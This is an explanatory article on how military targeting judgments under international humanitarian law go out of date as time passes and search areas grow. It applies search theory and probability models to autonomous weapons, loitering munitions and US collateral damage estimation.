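# How targeting judgments go out of date as time passes and the search area grows

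## What does a commander judge before a strike, and when is that judgment out of date?

A targeting judgment is the conclusion military staff reach before an attack about what a target is and which civilians are near it. They work from observations such as drone video, satellite images and patrol reports, each of which describes one place at one moment. A correct judgment can become wrong within hours if vehicles drive away, troops leave a building or a family comes home.

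Every weapon that takes time to arrive has this problem. It is larger for an autonomous weapon system, which selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once activated. Such a weapon may search an area for hours and strike whatever fits a stored description. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia left it unclear whether any future measures would be legally binding.

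### The three judgments

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what the parties may attack. The relevant rules are in a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually known as Additional Protocol I. Under it, those who plan or decide on an attack must satisfy themselves that the target is lawful, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and that they have taken every feasible precaution.

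Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature. Other objects qualify more briefly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, gives examples in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*: a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. So staff need to know what an object is and where it is, and, if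 it isn't military by nature, what the enemy is doing with it. People's status can change even faster. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier who surrenders or falls unconscious gains protection within seconds.

Even a lawful target may be off limits, because proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must therefore forecast the harm. This forecast, known as a collateral damage estimate, depends on who and what is near the target, such as how many people live next door, whether they are at home, and whether a clinic adjoins it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that neither the harm nor the advantage is easy to quantify, and that no fixed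 numerical ratio connects them. Both also change over time. The flat next door has more people in it in the evening, and destroying a radar may bring much less advantage after an air raid than before it.

The rule on precautions deals with time most directly. Attackers must do everything feasible, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances, to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can. They must also call off or pause an attack once it is clear that they have the wrong sort of target or that civilian harm would be excessive. A contributor to a Sanremo roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) described the duty as continuous, usually lasting until the attack is carried out and sometimes continuing during it. The ICRC concludes that information must be timely and up to date, and that attackers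 should keep collecting it up to the launch and, where feasible, after it. Precautions thus oblige the attacker to recheck the same facts that the other two judgments rely on: where the target is, what it is and who is near it.

### A chosen vehicle and any matching vehicle

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy troop carrier. An analyst has it on live video, parked beside an empty warehouse, with nobody else in view. The commander approves the strike, and a bomb hits the carrier half a minute later. A person has chosen the object, the place and, to within seconds, the time. A 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, describes this as applying force to a "where and when". The target can be anything whose position a person can fix, and a person still chooses the spot even if a computer does the aiming.

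Now suppose the commander knows only that several such carriers are somewhere in a district of fifty square kilometres. The unit launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that flies over an area until it finds a target or an operator gives it one, and then dives into the target. This one finds its own target using a target profile, a stored description such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. It strikes when its sensors detect a match. In Article 36's terms, this weapon applies force to a "what". Its search area, the ground in which it may find and strike a target, is the whole district, and it has fuel for four hours.

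Activation separates the two cases, because after it the weapon needs no human action to select and strike a target. The US Department of Defense also uses activation in its definition. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes it as covering a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes systems with a supervisor who can override them. Many loitering munitions fall outside it because an operator picks each target on a screen. Some very simple devices fit the general idea of an autonomous weapon. An anti-vehicle mine, for example, also has a target profile, such as "more than 150 kilograms on the pressure plate", and needs no artificial intelligence to act on it.

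At activation the user of the searching drone does not know which object it will strike, where, or when. The user can still make a judgment, but it has a different subject. In the first case it concerned one carrier next to one warehouse. In the second it has to be something like this: whatever matches the profile in this district during the next four hours will be a lawful target, and no strike on it will do excessive harm. (The ICRC holds that the law demands exactly this, for every strike the weapon might make.)

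That is harder to get right, partly because a profile only approximates what the user has in mind. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander may intend it for armoured vehicles, but every warm civilian engine in the area also matches the profile. Look-alikes are objects that may match the profile but are not lawful targets. To judge the attack, the commander has to know how many look-alikes there are and where they will be over the next few hours. The commander did not need to know this for the aimed bomb, because traffic two streets away could not set it off.

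The sensor reading that a searching drone takes seconds before it strikes updates only the facts encoded in its target profile. Its information about position is fresher than anything a commander could have had at launch, which is a large part of why armed forces want such weapons. A bomb aimed at fixed coordinates misses a carrier that has driven off, while a homing weapon follows it. But other facts can also change after launch. The ICRC describes a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front, and which is a military objective only while it is used that way. If the vehicle carries refugees on the way back, its engine is just as hot, so a heat sensor would register a match in both directions. Nor would the sensor show who was standing at the roadside. For how the vehicle is being used and who is nearby, the strike still depends on what people knew when they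 activated the weapon.

### Information age

The time between the last observation behind a judgment and the strike is its information age. It has two parts, and the decision falls between them. Write *t*<sub>o</sub> for the time of the last observation, *t*<sub>d</sub> for the time of the decision (for an autonomous weapon, its activation) and *t*<sub>s</sub> for the time of the strike. Then

information age = (*t*<sub>d</sub> − *t*<sub>o</sub>) + (*t*<sub>s</sub> − *t*<sub>d</sub>)

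The first bracket is the delay before the decision, while an image is in an analyst's queue or an entry is on a target list. The second is the delay after the decision, while the weapon flies or searches. For the parked carrier, the delays might be twenty and thirty seconds, so the judgment is fifty seconds old at impact. For the searching drone, suppose a reconnaissance flight covered the district at 06:00, the unit activated the weapon at 09:00, and the weapon can search until 13:00. The delay before the decision is three hours. The delay after it can be anywhere from zero to four hours, and nobody can know its length in advance. The judgment is therefore between three and seven hours old at the strike.

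Boulanin and colleagues similarly separate changes between a weapon's programming and its activation from changes between activation and the strike. Article 36 likewise separates the age of the initial information from the length of the search. The distinction matters because each delay needs its own remedy. A new reconnaissance flight just before launch removes most of the first delay, and a shorter search window reduces the second. Old information is also a problem for weapons that aren't autonomous. A strike with a bomb that reaches its target in minutes can still be based on a very old judgment if nobody has checked the file on the building for years.

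A single strike usually relies on facts of several ages. The position of the truck may be ten seconds old, the count of people in the street an hour old, and the belief that the building behind it is an empty warehouse two months old. Reporting only the youngest age makes the information behind the strike look more current than it is. Supervision can update some of this information. If an operator sees live video of the object that the drone has selected, and has enough time to call off the dive, the operator has made a fresh observation, and the age falls to the few seconds since that look. This applies only to what the video shows, so the information about who is inside the building is not updated.

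### Outdated, mistaken and misread

A strike can hit the wrong thing for reasons unrelated to elapsed time, and reports of wrong strikes often don't distinguish between the reasons. The example of a strike on a house shows how they differ.

Enemy soldiers are sleeping in a house on Monday. Staff observe this correctly and list the house as a target. On Tuesday the soldiers leave and the owners return, and on Wednesday a missile hits the house. The staff's judgment is outdated, meaning that it was right when they observed the facts but wrong when the weapon struck. Boulanin and colleagues use nearly the same example, along with a second in which the target does not change but civilians move close to it. In the second, the judgment of distinction is still correct, but the judgment of proportionality is out of date.

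If the soldiers had been in the house across the road all along, the judgment would have been mistaken from the start. Faulty intelligence would have put the wrong address on the list, and the strike would have been just as wrong on Monday, one second after the decision. Another check might have caught the error. The same can be true of a judgment that has gone out of date, which is one reason mistaken and outdated judgments are easy to confuse after the event.

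The remaining possibility is a sensor error, or misreading. The human judgment is still correct that the only carriers to strike in the district are the enemy's, but the weapon wrongly registers a shed roof in low sun as a vehicle. The equipment or its operating conditions cause this error, so better information about the district would not have prevented it.

When a weapon strikes a look-alike, the cause is usually the user's judgment about what would be in the area, not a sensor error. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which then strikes a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. The sensor and the target profile worked as designed, but the user had believed that no such civilian trucks would be there. That belief was mistaken from the start if the civilians were already on the road when the user activated the weapon,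 but it became outdated if they set out two hours later. A longer search allows more time for a judgment to become outdated.

None of the three is automatically a breach of the law. The proportionality rule concerns what attackers should have expected, and the duty to verify requires only what is feasible. Quéguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, says the rules on precautions are worded flexibly because mistakes and misjudgments are inevitable. Much of the legal argument over an outdated judgment is therefore about whether the attacker could have foreseen the change.

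### The claim to be tested

The usual view is that a commander's original judgment becomes a less reliable guide to the actual strike as more time passes, the area grows and the situation on the ground changes faster. The pace of change, often called dynamism, covers any fact that matters to the attack, such as who is present and what the buildings are used for. Article 36 made almost the same claim in 2019, adding the number of strikes and their destructive power to the list. The ICRC likewise holds that a larger area, a longer operation and a more dynamic situation make changes that invalidate the user's assessment more likely and greater in scale.

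Both organisations argue from how the weapons work and give no rates, so the argument could be wrong or hold only in some cases. Some facts change little with time. A warship is still a warship after four hours, but the troops in the hotel may have left. The variables can also work in opposite directions. The user's assumptions could hold up better during a day-long search of empty sea than during ten minutes over a market town, and in that case a limit on hours alone or square kilometres alone would restrict the wrong weapon.

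## How does knowledge of a target go out of date?

A vehicle's position is usually the first fact about it to go out of date. The error in an old position is also the easiest to calculate, because the vehicle can have moved no farther than its speed allows since it was last seen. Status, meaning whether the law permits an attack on the target, has no such limit and can change even for a fixed target such as a building.

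### The growing circle

An analyst sees a vehicle at a crossroads and then loses it under cloud. If its top speed is *v*, it can have travelled no further than *vt* after time *t*, so it must be somewhere in a circle of that radius around the crossroads:

area = π(*vt*)²

At 30 km/h the vehicle can be 1 km away after two minutes, and the circle covers about 3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the radius is 10 km and the area is 314 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 2,800 square kilometres, larger than Luxembourg. The area grows with the square of both the delay and the speed, so doubling either one quadruples it.

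On land the circle is an upper bound, because it assumes the vehicle can drive in a straight line in any direction, even through houses and across rivers. On a grid of city streets that run only north to south or east to west, the vehicle can reach a diamond-shaped area of 2(*vt*)², about 64% of the circle. If the crossroads is on the only passable road in a valley, a searcher who is 20 minutes late has to check 20 km of road instead of 314 square kilometres. Bends and traffic further reduce how far the vehicle can get. However, civilian vehicles use the same roads. The bound also holds only if the vehicle's top speed is 30 km/h.

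A commander who still wants to destroy the vehicle after it has left the crossroads needs a weapon that can search the whole area the vehicle could have reached by then. A unit that could have searched 3 square kilometres has to search a hundred times as much if it starts 18 minutes later, with correspondingly more chances of meeting a look-alike.

### Searching for a target that has fled

Naval analysts worked on this problem in the Second World War. A submarine that torpedoed a ship gave away its position, because the burning ship marked where it had been, and the escorts then tried to find it again. Hohzaki and Washburn (2001), in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, use "flaming datum problem" for any hunt in which a mobile target reveals its position at one moment and its crew knows it has done so. They also mention a land example, in which a vehicle launches a missile and the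 enemy detects and locates the launch. Analysts call the growing circle of positions the target could have reached the "farthest-on circle", and the delay before the search begins the "time late".

The mathematician Bernard Koopman studied the search for a submarine that flees at a known speed on a fixed course that the searcher doesn't know. The submarine is then somewhere on the edge of a growing circle, and the searcher's best track is generally some kind of spiral that follows this edge outwards. But a submarine can defeat a spiral by turning or slowing down, so later analysts often assumed that the target was equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle.

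That assumption leads to a simple formula, which Paul Coggins published in 1971 and which Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, derived again and tested. Let the searcher cover *Q* square kilometres an hour, which is its speed times the width of the strip it can see. During a short interval d*t*, it covers *Q* d*t* out of an area of π(*vt*)², so its chance of finding the target in that interval is *Q* d*t* / π(*vt*)². Adding up these chances from the time late, τ, to the end of the search at time *t* gives the expected number of finds:

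*n* = (*Q* / π*v*²) × (1/τ − 1/*t*)

If the intervals are independent, the chance of at least one find is 1 − exp(−*n*). As the search goes on, 1/*t* shrinks towards zero but 1/τ stays the same, so the time late sets a maximum chance of success, however long the search lasts.

A drone that flies at 100 km/h and sees a strip 1 km wide has at most a 65% chance of finding the vehicle from the crossroads, however long it searches, if it starts two minutes after the sighting. The limit is 10% if it starts after 20 minutes and less than 4% if it starts after an hour. Half of the expected finds in an endless search come within a period equal to the initial delay, so a drone that starts 20 minutes late can expect as much from its first 20 minutes as from all the time that follows. Long endurance is therefore a poor substitute for starting promptly, at least when the target keeps running.

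The independence assumption is doubtful, since neither the searcher nor the target can jump from place to place. Washburn checked the formula with a video game, which officer-students at the US Naval Postgraduate School played between 1978 and 1980. The evader fled unseen for ten seconds while the pursuer's joystick was disabled, and the pursuer then had 50 seconds to catch the evader. The results were statistically compatible with the formula for three of the four combinations of pursuer speed and detection width that Washburn tried. In the fourth, pursuers caught far fewer evaders than predicted, possibly because lack of skill hurt pursuers more than evaders. One pursuer flew several fruitless spirals before realising that the evader had gone back to the centre and stayed there.

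*Offensive Search*, a chapter from the US Navy's wartime research on anti-submarine operations, reports how often ships in real hunts regained contact with a submarine after an attack. They succeeded in 10 of 19 cases (53%) when they began searching after 22 minutes on average, and in 3 of 12 (25%) when they began after 90 minutes. With so few cases, chance alone could produce a gap of this size. The drop fits the theory, but only on the assumption that each ship covered about half the area per hour that earlier estimates suggested.

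Delay also matters in modern helicopter searches. In *Where to Dip?*, Ben Yoash, Atkinson and Kress (2018) modelled a helicopter that lowers a sonar into the water at one spot after another. They found that the submarine's speed and the helicopter's arrival time were the most critical factors, while a faster helicopter brought diminishing returns. If the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle it could have reached, the chance of finding it on the first dip is inversely proportional to the square of the time since it was last located. For a sonar with a radius of two nautical miles and a submarine that can travel at eight knots, their formula gives a 25% chance after half an hour, 6% after an hour and under 2% after two hours.

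The ceiling depends on the target's ability to keep running at top speed. A submerged diesel submarine runs on batteries, and Hohzaki and Washburn calculate that a typical modern one can keep up 15 knots for only about 2.3 hours. Their later paper, *An Approximation for a Continuous Datum Search Game with Energy Constraint* (2003), works through an example in which power use rises with the square of speed. Once the battery becomes the limit, the area within reach grows only in proportion to time, and the expected number of finds keeps rising slowly as the search continues. A lorry with a full tank doesn't face this limit during a four-hour search, so the simple circle is the better guide for most land targets.

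A sighting also loses its value once the searcher would do as well without it. There were always some submarines in the Atlantic, so an aircraft on routine patrol could expect to meet one now and then. *Offensive Search* estimates that following up a lost contact with a surfaced submarine gave better odds than routine patrol for about 10 to 20 hours. After that, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle so large that the sighting no longer improved the aircraft's odds.

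### Maximum ages in army doctrine

Armies deal with the same problem by estimating how long each type of target stays put. The US Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), calls this period the dwell time. If more than the dwell time has passed since someone detected the target, staff must verify the report before they declare a target, even if the report is accurate and the source reliable. Until they do, the target is only a "suspected target", which units must confirm before they engage.

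Dwell time is one part of the target selection standards, the criteria by which staff decide whether a piece of enemy activity counts as a target. The standards also cover how accurately the report gives the position, how large the target is, and whether it is moving. *FM 3-60* includes a sample table in which "timeliness" is the time within which a valid target must reach the weapon that will engage it:

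| Target | Timeliness | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access point | 10 minutes | 50 m |
| Tor surface-to-air missile system | 15 minutes | 200 m |
| Heavy multiple rocket launcher | 30 minutes | 100 m |
| Counter-battery radar | 30 minutes | 200 m |
| Drone ground control station | 1 hour | 100 m |
| Forward arming and refuelling point | 1 hour | 200 m |
| Printing facility | 2 hours | 50 m |
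| Ammunition holding point | 6 hours | 200 m |

In these examples, the report on the ammunition may be 24 times as old as the report on the Tor, but units draw up their own standards.

The figures make sense only if the targets stand still. A Tor driving at 30 km/h leaves a 200-metre radius in 24 seconds, and after 15 minutes it could be anywhere in a circle of 177 square kilometres. If the crew has moved in that time, the report is useless for artillery, however precise it was. For mobile targets, *FM 3-60* therefore says that tracking is often necessary to keep the location current. The required accuracy also depends on the weapon. In the manual's example, an enemy artillery battery's position must be accurate to 150 metres for an attack by cannon, but only to 1 kilometre for attack aircraft, presumably because the aircrew can look for the battery when they arrive. A homing munition can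 work with an old position for the same reason.

Meeting such a standard doesn't guarantee that the target is still there. Suppose launchers always stay in one place for exactly 30 minutes, and a drone spots one at a random moment during its stay. The launcher may have just arrived or be about to leave, so the chance that it is still there 15 minutes later is only 50%, even though the report is well within the half-hour limit. The limit is most reliable when staff know when the target arrived, which they often don't.

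Dwell time also depends on what the crew knows. A launcher parked under trees may stay all day, but if it fires, its crew knows that this may have revealed its position and has a strong reason to leave at once. Dwell time concerns only location, so a report can meet the standard even if the crew has since surrendered.

### The chance that a fact still holds

Whether a lorry is still carrying soldiers is a yes-or-no question, and nothing comparable to a top speed limits how soon the answer can change. The simplest model assumes that the fact changes at a constant average rate, *h*. In a short interval d*t* the chance of a change is *h* d*t*, so the chance of no change is 1 − *h* d*t*. Multiplying these chances together for every interval up to time *t* gives

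chance that the fact still holds = exp(−*ht*)

In an illustrative case where the fact changes once every five hours on average, *h* is 0.2 per hour. The chance that the fact still holds is then 95% after 15 minutes, 82% after one hour and 17% after nine hours. Nine hours is the maximum endurance that Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites for the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition. The 17% would apply to a weapon with the same endurance that attacks vehicles whose military use ends at random, after five hours on average. It doesn't apply to the Harpy, which attacks enemy radars, because their status changes much less often.

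The clock in this formula has to start at the last observation. In the earlier example of the drone searching a district, three hours passed between the reconnaissance flight and activation, and the search could last another four. At the same rate of change, a fact observed on that flight has a 55% chance of still holding at activation and a 25% chance at the end of the search. Somebody who started counting at activation would get 100% and 45%. In this case the three hours before launch do more damage than the four hours after it, and a shorter search would not repair that damage. (Read backwards, the formula gives an expiry time. A commander who wants to be 90% sure has about half an hour from the observation.)

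Most judgments rest on several facts. If the facts change independently, the chance that all of them still hold is the product of their individual chances. If a strike is lawful only while three facts all hold, and each changes every five hours on average, then after an hour each fact has an 82% chance of still holding, but the chance that all three do is 55%. A staff that checks the facts one by one can therefore find each of them acceptable even when the judgment as a whole is only slightly more likely than not to hold.

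The formula exp(−*ht*) gives the chance that nothing has changed, but some facts change back. A lorry takes soldiers to the front, carries refugees on the way back and then picks up more soldiers. If both kinds of change happen every five hours on average, the chance that the lorry is carrying soldiers nine hours after someone saw them board is about 51%, rather than the 17% that the formula gives. By then the commander knows little more than that such lorries carry soldiers half the time. An old observation of status, like the old submarine contact, thus becomes little more useful than general knowledge about the area. The lorry is still a very poor target, because it carries refugees half the time.

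### When a constant rate misleads

A constant rate fits changes that come at random, such as a commander's unplanned decision to move a unit, but it fits scheduled changes badly. Suppose a patrol observes troops in a school at 06:00, and the troops have orders to leave at 18:00. A model with an average stay of 12 hours puts the chance that they are still there at 40% at 17:00 and 34% at 19:00. If the troops follow their orders, the real figures are 100% and zero. An attacker who knows the timetable can rely on the patrol's report until 18:00, but one who doesn't may strike at 18:30, when the troops have left and the model's estimate is only slightly lower than it was an hour earlier. Ceasefires, curfews, shift changes and prayer times also follow schedules, so a local calendar can be more useful than a good estimate of *h*.

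The model also treats a launcher that has been in place for 29 minutes as no more likely to leave in the next minute than one that has just arrived, which is clearly wrong for crews that follow a drill. The rate also changes when people react to events. The first explosion in a district may send every driver off the road and every soldier out of the buildings, and a weapon that can strike several times would then base its later strikes on a situation that its first strike ended. Multiplying the chances for separate facts fails here too, because one event changes all of them at once.

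Using one average rate for a mixed group causes a less obvious error. If half the requisitioned lorries in a district serve for one hour on average and the other half for ten, 64% are still in military use after an hour. After nine hours 20% are, nearly all of them from the long-serving half. Applying the average of the two rates to every lorry gives a close figure after an hour, 58%, but less than 1% after nine hours. Most of the short-serving lorries leave military use early, and those that remain leave more slowly than the average rate implies. A rate measured over the first hour can therefore greatly underestimate how many lorries are still in military use after nine.

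Some of these errors make the formula's result too high and others make it too low, so no single correction fixes them all. The formula is still useful for comparing delays and for showing how quickly the uncertainty in several facts adds up. Its prediction about a particular building is only as good as the local knowledge used to set the rate.

### Which targets keep their status

The ICRC argues that the rule of distinction limits autonomous weapons to targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike. This implies that targets can be ranked by how stable their classification is. The table gives one such ranking, with rough estimates of the time spans for illustration.

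| Target | How long the status typically lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Warship or military radar | Months or years | Capture, surrender or destruction |
| Building that houses troops | Hours to weeks | The troops leave |
| Requisitioned lorry | One journey to several days | The soldiers get out, or the army returns the lorry |
| Soldier in combat | Unpredictable, and can end within seconds | Surrender, wounds or unconsciousness |

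Warships and radars come first because they are military by nature. The ICRC says they are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. For example, a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine is less likely to strike a merchant ship by mistake. Even the classification of warships and radars isn't permanent, because destroying them must still offer a military advantage at the time.

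The order of the two middle rows can reverse, since an army may keep a lorry for the rest of the war and a sniper may use a building for ten minutes. It is even harder to say how long an object will remain a target when it qualifies because of the enemy's plans. A bridge that enemy forces intend to cross can lose its status when a headquarters picks another route, and nothing at the bridge would show the change. Additional Protocol I also presumes, in case of doubt, that objects which normally serve civilian purposes are civilian. Doubt grows as information gets older, so an attacker relying on old information is more likely to have to treat such an object as civilian.

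A target's status and position often don't change together. A Tor launcher remains a military objective wherever it drives, but its reported position may be good for only 15 minutes. A hotel stays in place, but its status can change when the troops inside leave. A homing sensor can correct for the launcher's movement, but it can't detect that the troops have left the hotel. This is a good reason to judge a weapon by the facts its sensors can't recheck, and it explains why long flights against radars have caused less legal concern than short flights against vehicles in civilian hands would.

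People come last. A soldier's status can change within seconds, but it doesn't necessarily change often, and a soldier in barracks may remain a lawful target for months. Under fire, such changes become much more frequent because combat wounds people and makes them surrender. A weapon's own strike can turn the survivors into protected persons before the next munition arrives. Even someone watching may find the change hard to recognise. The ICRC notes that some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to negotiate. It also warns that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it.

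## How does an estimate of civilian presence go out of date?

A target can stay in one place and keep its legal status while the people around it come and go. Near an ammunition depot, for example, a passing bus is gone within a minute, neighbours come home every evening, and displaced families may live in the warehouse across the road for months. Parts of the same collateral damage estimate therefore go out of date at very different speeds.

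### How armed forces estimate who is nearby

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US commands, sets out a detailed method for estimating collateral damage. Defense Daily reports that commands now use a classified successor. Other armed forces have their own methods. In France, the joint doctrine centre CICDE (2014) presented one as an aid to decisions rather than a set of restrictions.

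The US method has five levels. An analyst starts with a danger zone around the target, whose radius depends on the weapon, and looks for homes, schools, hospitals and other civilian places inside it. (At the first three levels, the edge of the zone is where the risk of a serious wound to someone standing in the open falls below 10%.) If the zone contains no such place, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally ends. Otherwise the analyst tries to shrink the zone, for example by choosing a smaller warhead or a fuze that lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes. If civilian places still remain inside, the analyst goes on to the fifth level and estimates the number of casualties:

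casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For a guided bomb, the casualty factor is 1 for outdoor places and for buildings that reach into the inner half of the zone. It is 0.25 for buildings that reach into only the outer half. The number of people comes from a table of 26 kinds of place, from slum housing to stadiums, with separate columns for day, night and special events. Each command is responsible for its own region's figures.

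Analysts can replace a figure from the table with local observation. Intelligence staff watch a place over time to build up a picture of what people normally do there, called a pattern of life. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave this work more priority from 2009, according to CNA (2018), an American research organisation. Civilian casualties from the force's operations fell, without apparent harm to its missions. But the force also changed its guidance, training and tactics, so the fall doesn't show how much the pattern-of-life work contributed.

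Commands also keep no-strike lists of places that the law protects, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and refugee camps. An entry gives the place's location and function and, if known, how many people work there and when. The list helps an analyst find protected places inside the danger zone, but it can't show how many people are in them today.

Each kind of information involves its own assumption about time. Some of the rules were firmer in the 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction.

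| Information | Assumption or rule about time |
|---|---|
| Images of the area | In 2009, no older than 90 days, or 180 if nothing suggested a change. In 2015, analysts could use older images but had to tell the commander about the added risk |
| No-strike list | In 2009, commands had to update it at least once a year. In 2015, they set their own procedures. Both editions require a check against the latest list before an attack |
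| Population table | One figure for day and one for night, with twilight as the default boundary |
| Pattern of life | Valid only while someone keeps the observations up to date |
| People passing through | Not counted, unless intelligence makes their presence predictable |

A 90-day limit is more reasonable for finding buildings, its main purpose, than for tracking a bus that passes in a minute, because most buildings are still there three months later. The rule for pattern of life is much stricter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a refined casualty estimate to remain valid only while staff maintain both the identification of the target and the pattern-of-life data. If a drone is searching a district that nobody else is watching, the refined estimate has lapsed, and the commander returns to the figures in the table.

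Fresh observation doesn't help if people misread what they see. In Uruzgan province in 2010, the crew of a US Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and took the occupants for fighters. Imagery analysts had reported children, but the soldiers who decided to attack never heard this, and the strike caused 23 civilian casualties. CNA found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. A more accurate count of civilians near the target wouldn't prevent these casualties, because the attackers mistake the civilians for the target itself.

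### People passing through

The US method leaves out civilians whose presence near the target analysts cannot predict with reasonable certainty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give cars on the road and people walking down the street as examples. The fourth level of the method also assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments. Analysts must still allow for people outdoors whose presence they can predict, such as those in rush-hour traffic or at a football match or parade. A "low" estimate can therefore mean that the danger zone contains no known civilian place, even if people regularly walk through it.

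A drone crew that watches a track for a day can count the people who use it and calculate a risk from the average, even though nobody can predict that a particular cyclist will pass at 10:42.

Suppose people enter the danger zone twice an hour on average, at random times, and each stays for three minutes. Anyone in the zone at a given moment must have entered during the previous three minutes. The average number of entries in three minutes is 0.1, so the chance of none is exp(−0.1), or 90.5%. Someone is therefore in the zone 9.5% of the time. This background rate is the best estimate available to an analyst who knows how often people enter and how long they stay but hasn't looked at the zone recently.

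Now a drone crew looks and sees that the zone is empty. One minute later, the only people who can be there are those who entered during that minute. The average number of entries in a minute is 0.033, which gives a 3% chance that someone is there. In general, if people enter at an average rate *r* and stay for a time *s*, then at a time *t* after the zone was empty

chance that someone is there = 1 − exp(−*r* × the smaller of *t* and *s*)

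The chance that a civilian is present grows for three minutes after the crew looks, then levels off because people leave as often as they arrive. Even then, the chance that someone has entered at some point since the crew looked keeps growing.

| Time since the zone was empty | Someone is there now | Someone has entered since |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 minute | 3% | 3% |
| 2 minutes | 6% | 6% |
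| 3 minutes | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 minutes | 9.5% | 28% |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 86% |

Which column to use depends on the weapon. A bomb that explodes at a moment unrelated to the traffic can harm only the people who are there at that moment, so the risk an hour after the observation is 9.5%. The 86% figure applies to a mine that anyone entering the zone would set off. The risk from a weapon that strikes several times falls in between. If it makes four strikes in places like this one, at well-separated times, the chance that somebody is in the zone during at least one of them is 33%.

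After three minutes, the observation that the zone was empty is no more useful to the analyst than the average for that track. The same is true if the crew sees one person in the zone, because that person will certainly have left three minutes later, and the chance that someone is there is back to 9.5%.

How long an observation stays useful depends on how long people stay, not on how many of them there are. With 20 entries an hour instead of two, the background rate is 63%, but the observation still loses its value after three minutes. If some people hurry through and others stop to talk, its value fades gradually, but the background rate is the same as long as the average stay is three minutes. A family sleeping in a house for eight hours stays much longer than a pedestrian passing through, so one look in the late evening can be useful for most of the night.

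A time limit protects passers-by only if it ends the search while the last look is still a better guide to their presence than the background rate, which on this track means within three minutes. Cutting a search from four hours to one would leave the chance of a passer-by at 9.5% for nearly the whole search. Ending it one minute after the last look would keep the chance at 3% or less, and an operator who can still call off the strike ten seconds before impact would bring it down to 0.6%. A shorter search may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as the risk that the target's status changes.

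Beyond that point, the attacker has to reduce the background rate itself, for example by choosing a quieter place or by keeping people out. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures exclude them. If a fence keeps everyone out, the estimate stays accurate for as long as the fence is effective, however long the weapon is active.

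The US method records no expected casualties on this track. If a command carried out 100 strikes in places like it, each with a "low" estimate, it should expect someone to be in the danger zone in nine or ten of them. Some of those people would not be hurt, particularly those near the edge of the zone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as conservative, and in several respects it is. For instance, analysts round casualty estimates up to the next whole number and use standard maximum densities for special events. But the method underestimates casualties among people passing through. Defense Daily quotes a more general argument that if the United States is systematically underestimating civilian casualties, recalibrating the process could correct the error.

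The omission doesn't settle the legal question, because the Joint Chiefs say the method neither limits nor increases a commander's obligations under the law of war. The ICRC holds that users of autonomous weapons must account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. A commander whose staff have watched the track can foresee that two people an hour will use it, even if an individual cyclist is hardly foreseeable.

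### The daily cycle

The background rate changes during the day. Suppose that two people an hour use the track at five in the morning and 60 an hour use it at eight, when the shift at a nearby factory begins. The chance that someone is in the danger zone is then 9.5% at five and 95% at eight. A weapon that starts its search at five with a correct estimate may strike at eight, when that estimate is about ten times too low. A time limit helps here if it ends the search before people set off for work. But the time of day matters more than the length of the search. A four-hour search that begins at one in the morning may put fewer passers-by at risk than a ten-minute search at eight.

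The population table deals with the same problem for buildings. Take a target that stands between a block of flats and an office, with 5,000 square feet of the flats and 4,000 square feet of the office in the outer half of the danger zone. For illustration, let the flats hold two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six by night, and let the office hold ten by day and 0.5 by night. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the formula gives:

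| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Flats | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Office | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total, rounded up | 13 | 8 |

US rules of engagement set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. A strike expected to exceed it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated the decision. If the cutoff in this example is ten, the estimate is "low" at night and "high" by day, so the analyst adds the restriction "Night attack only". Without the office, a daytime strike would be safer.

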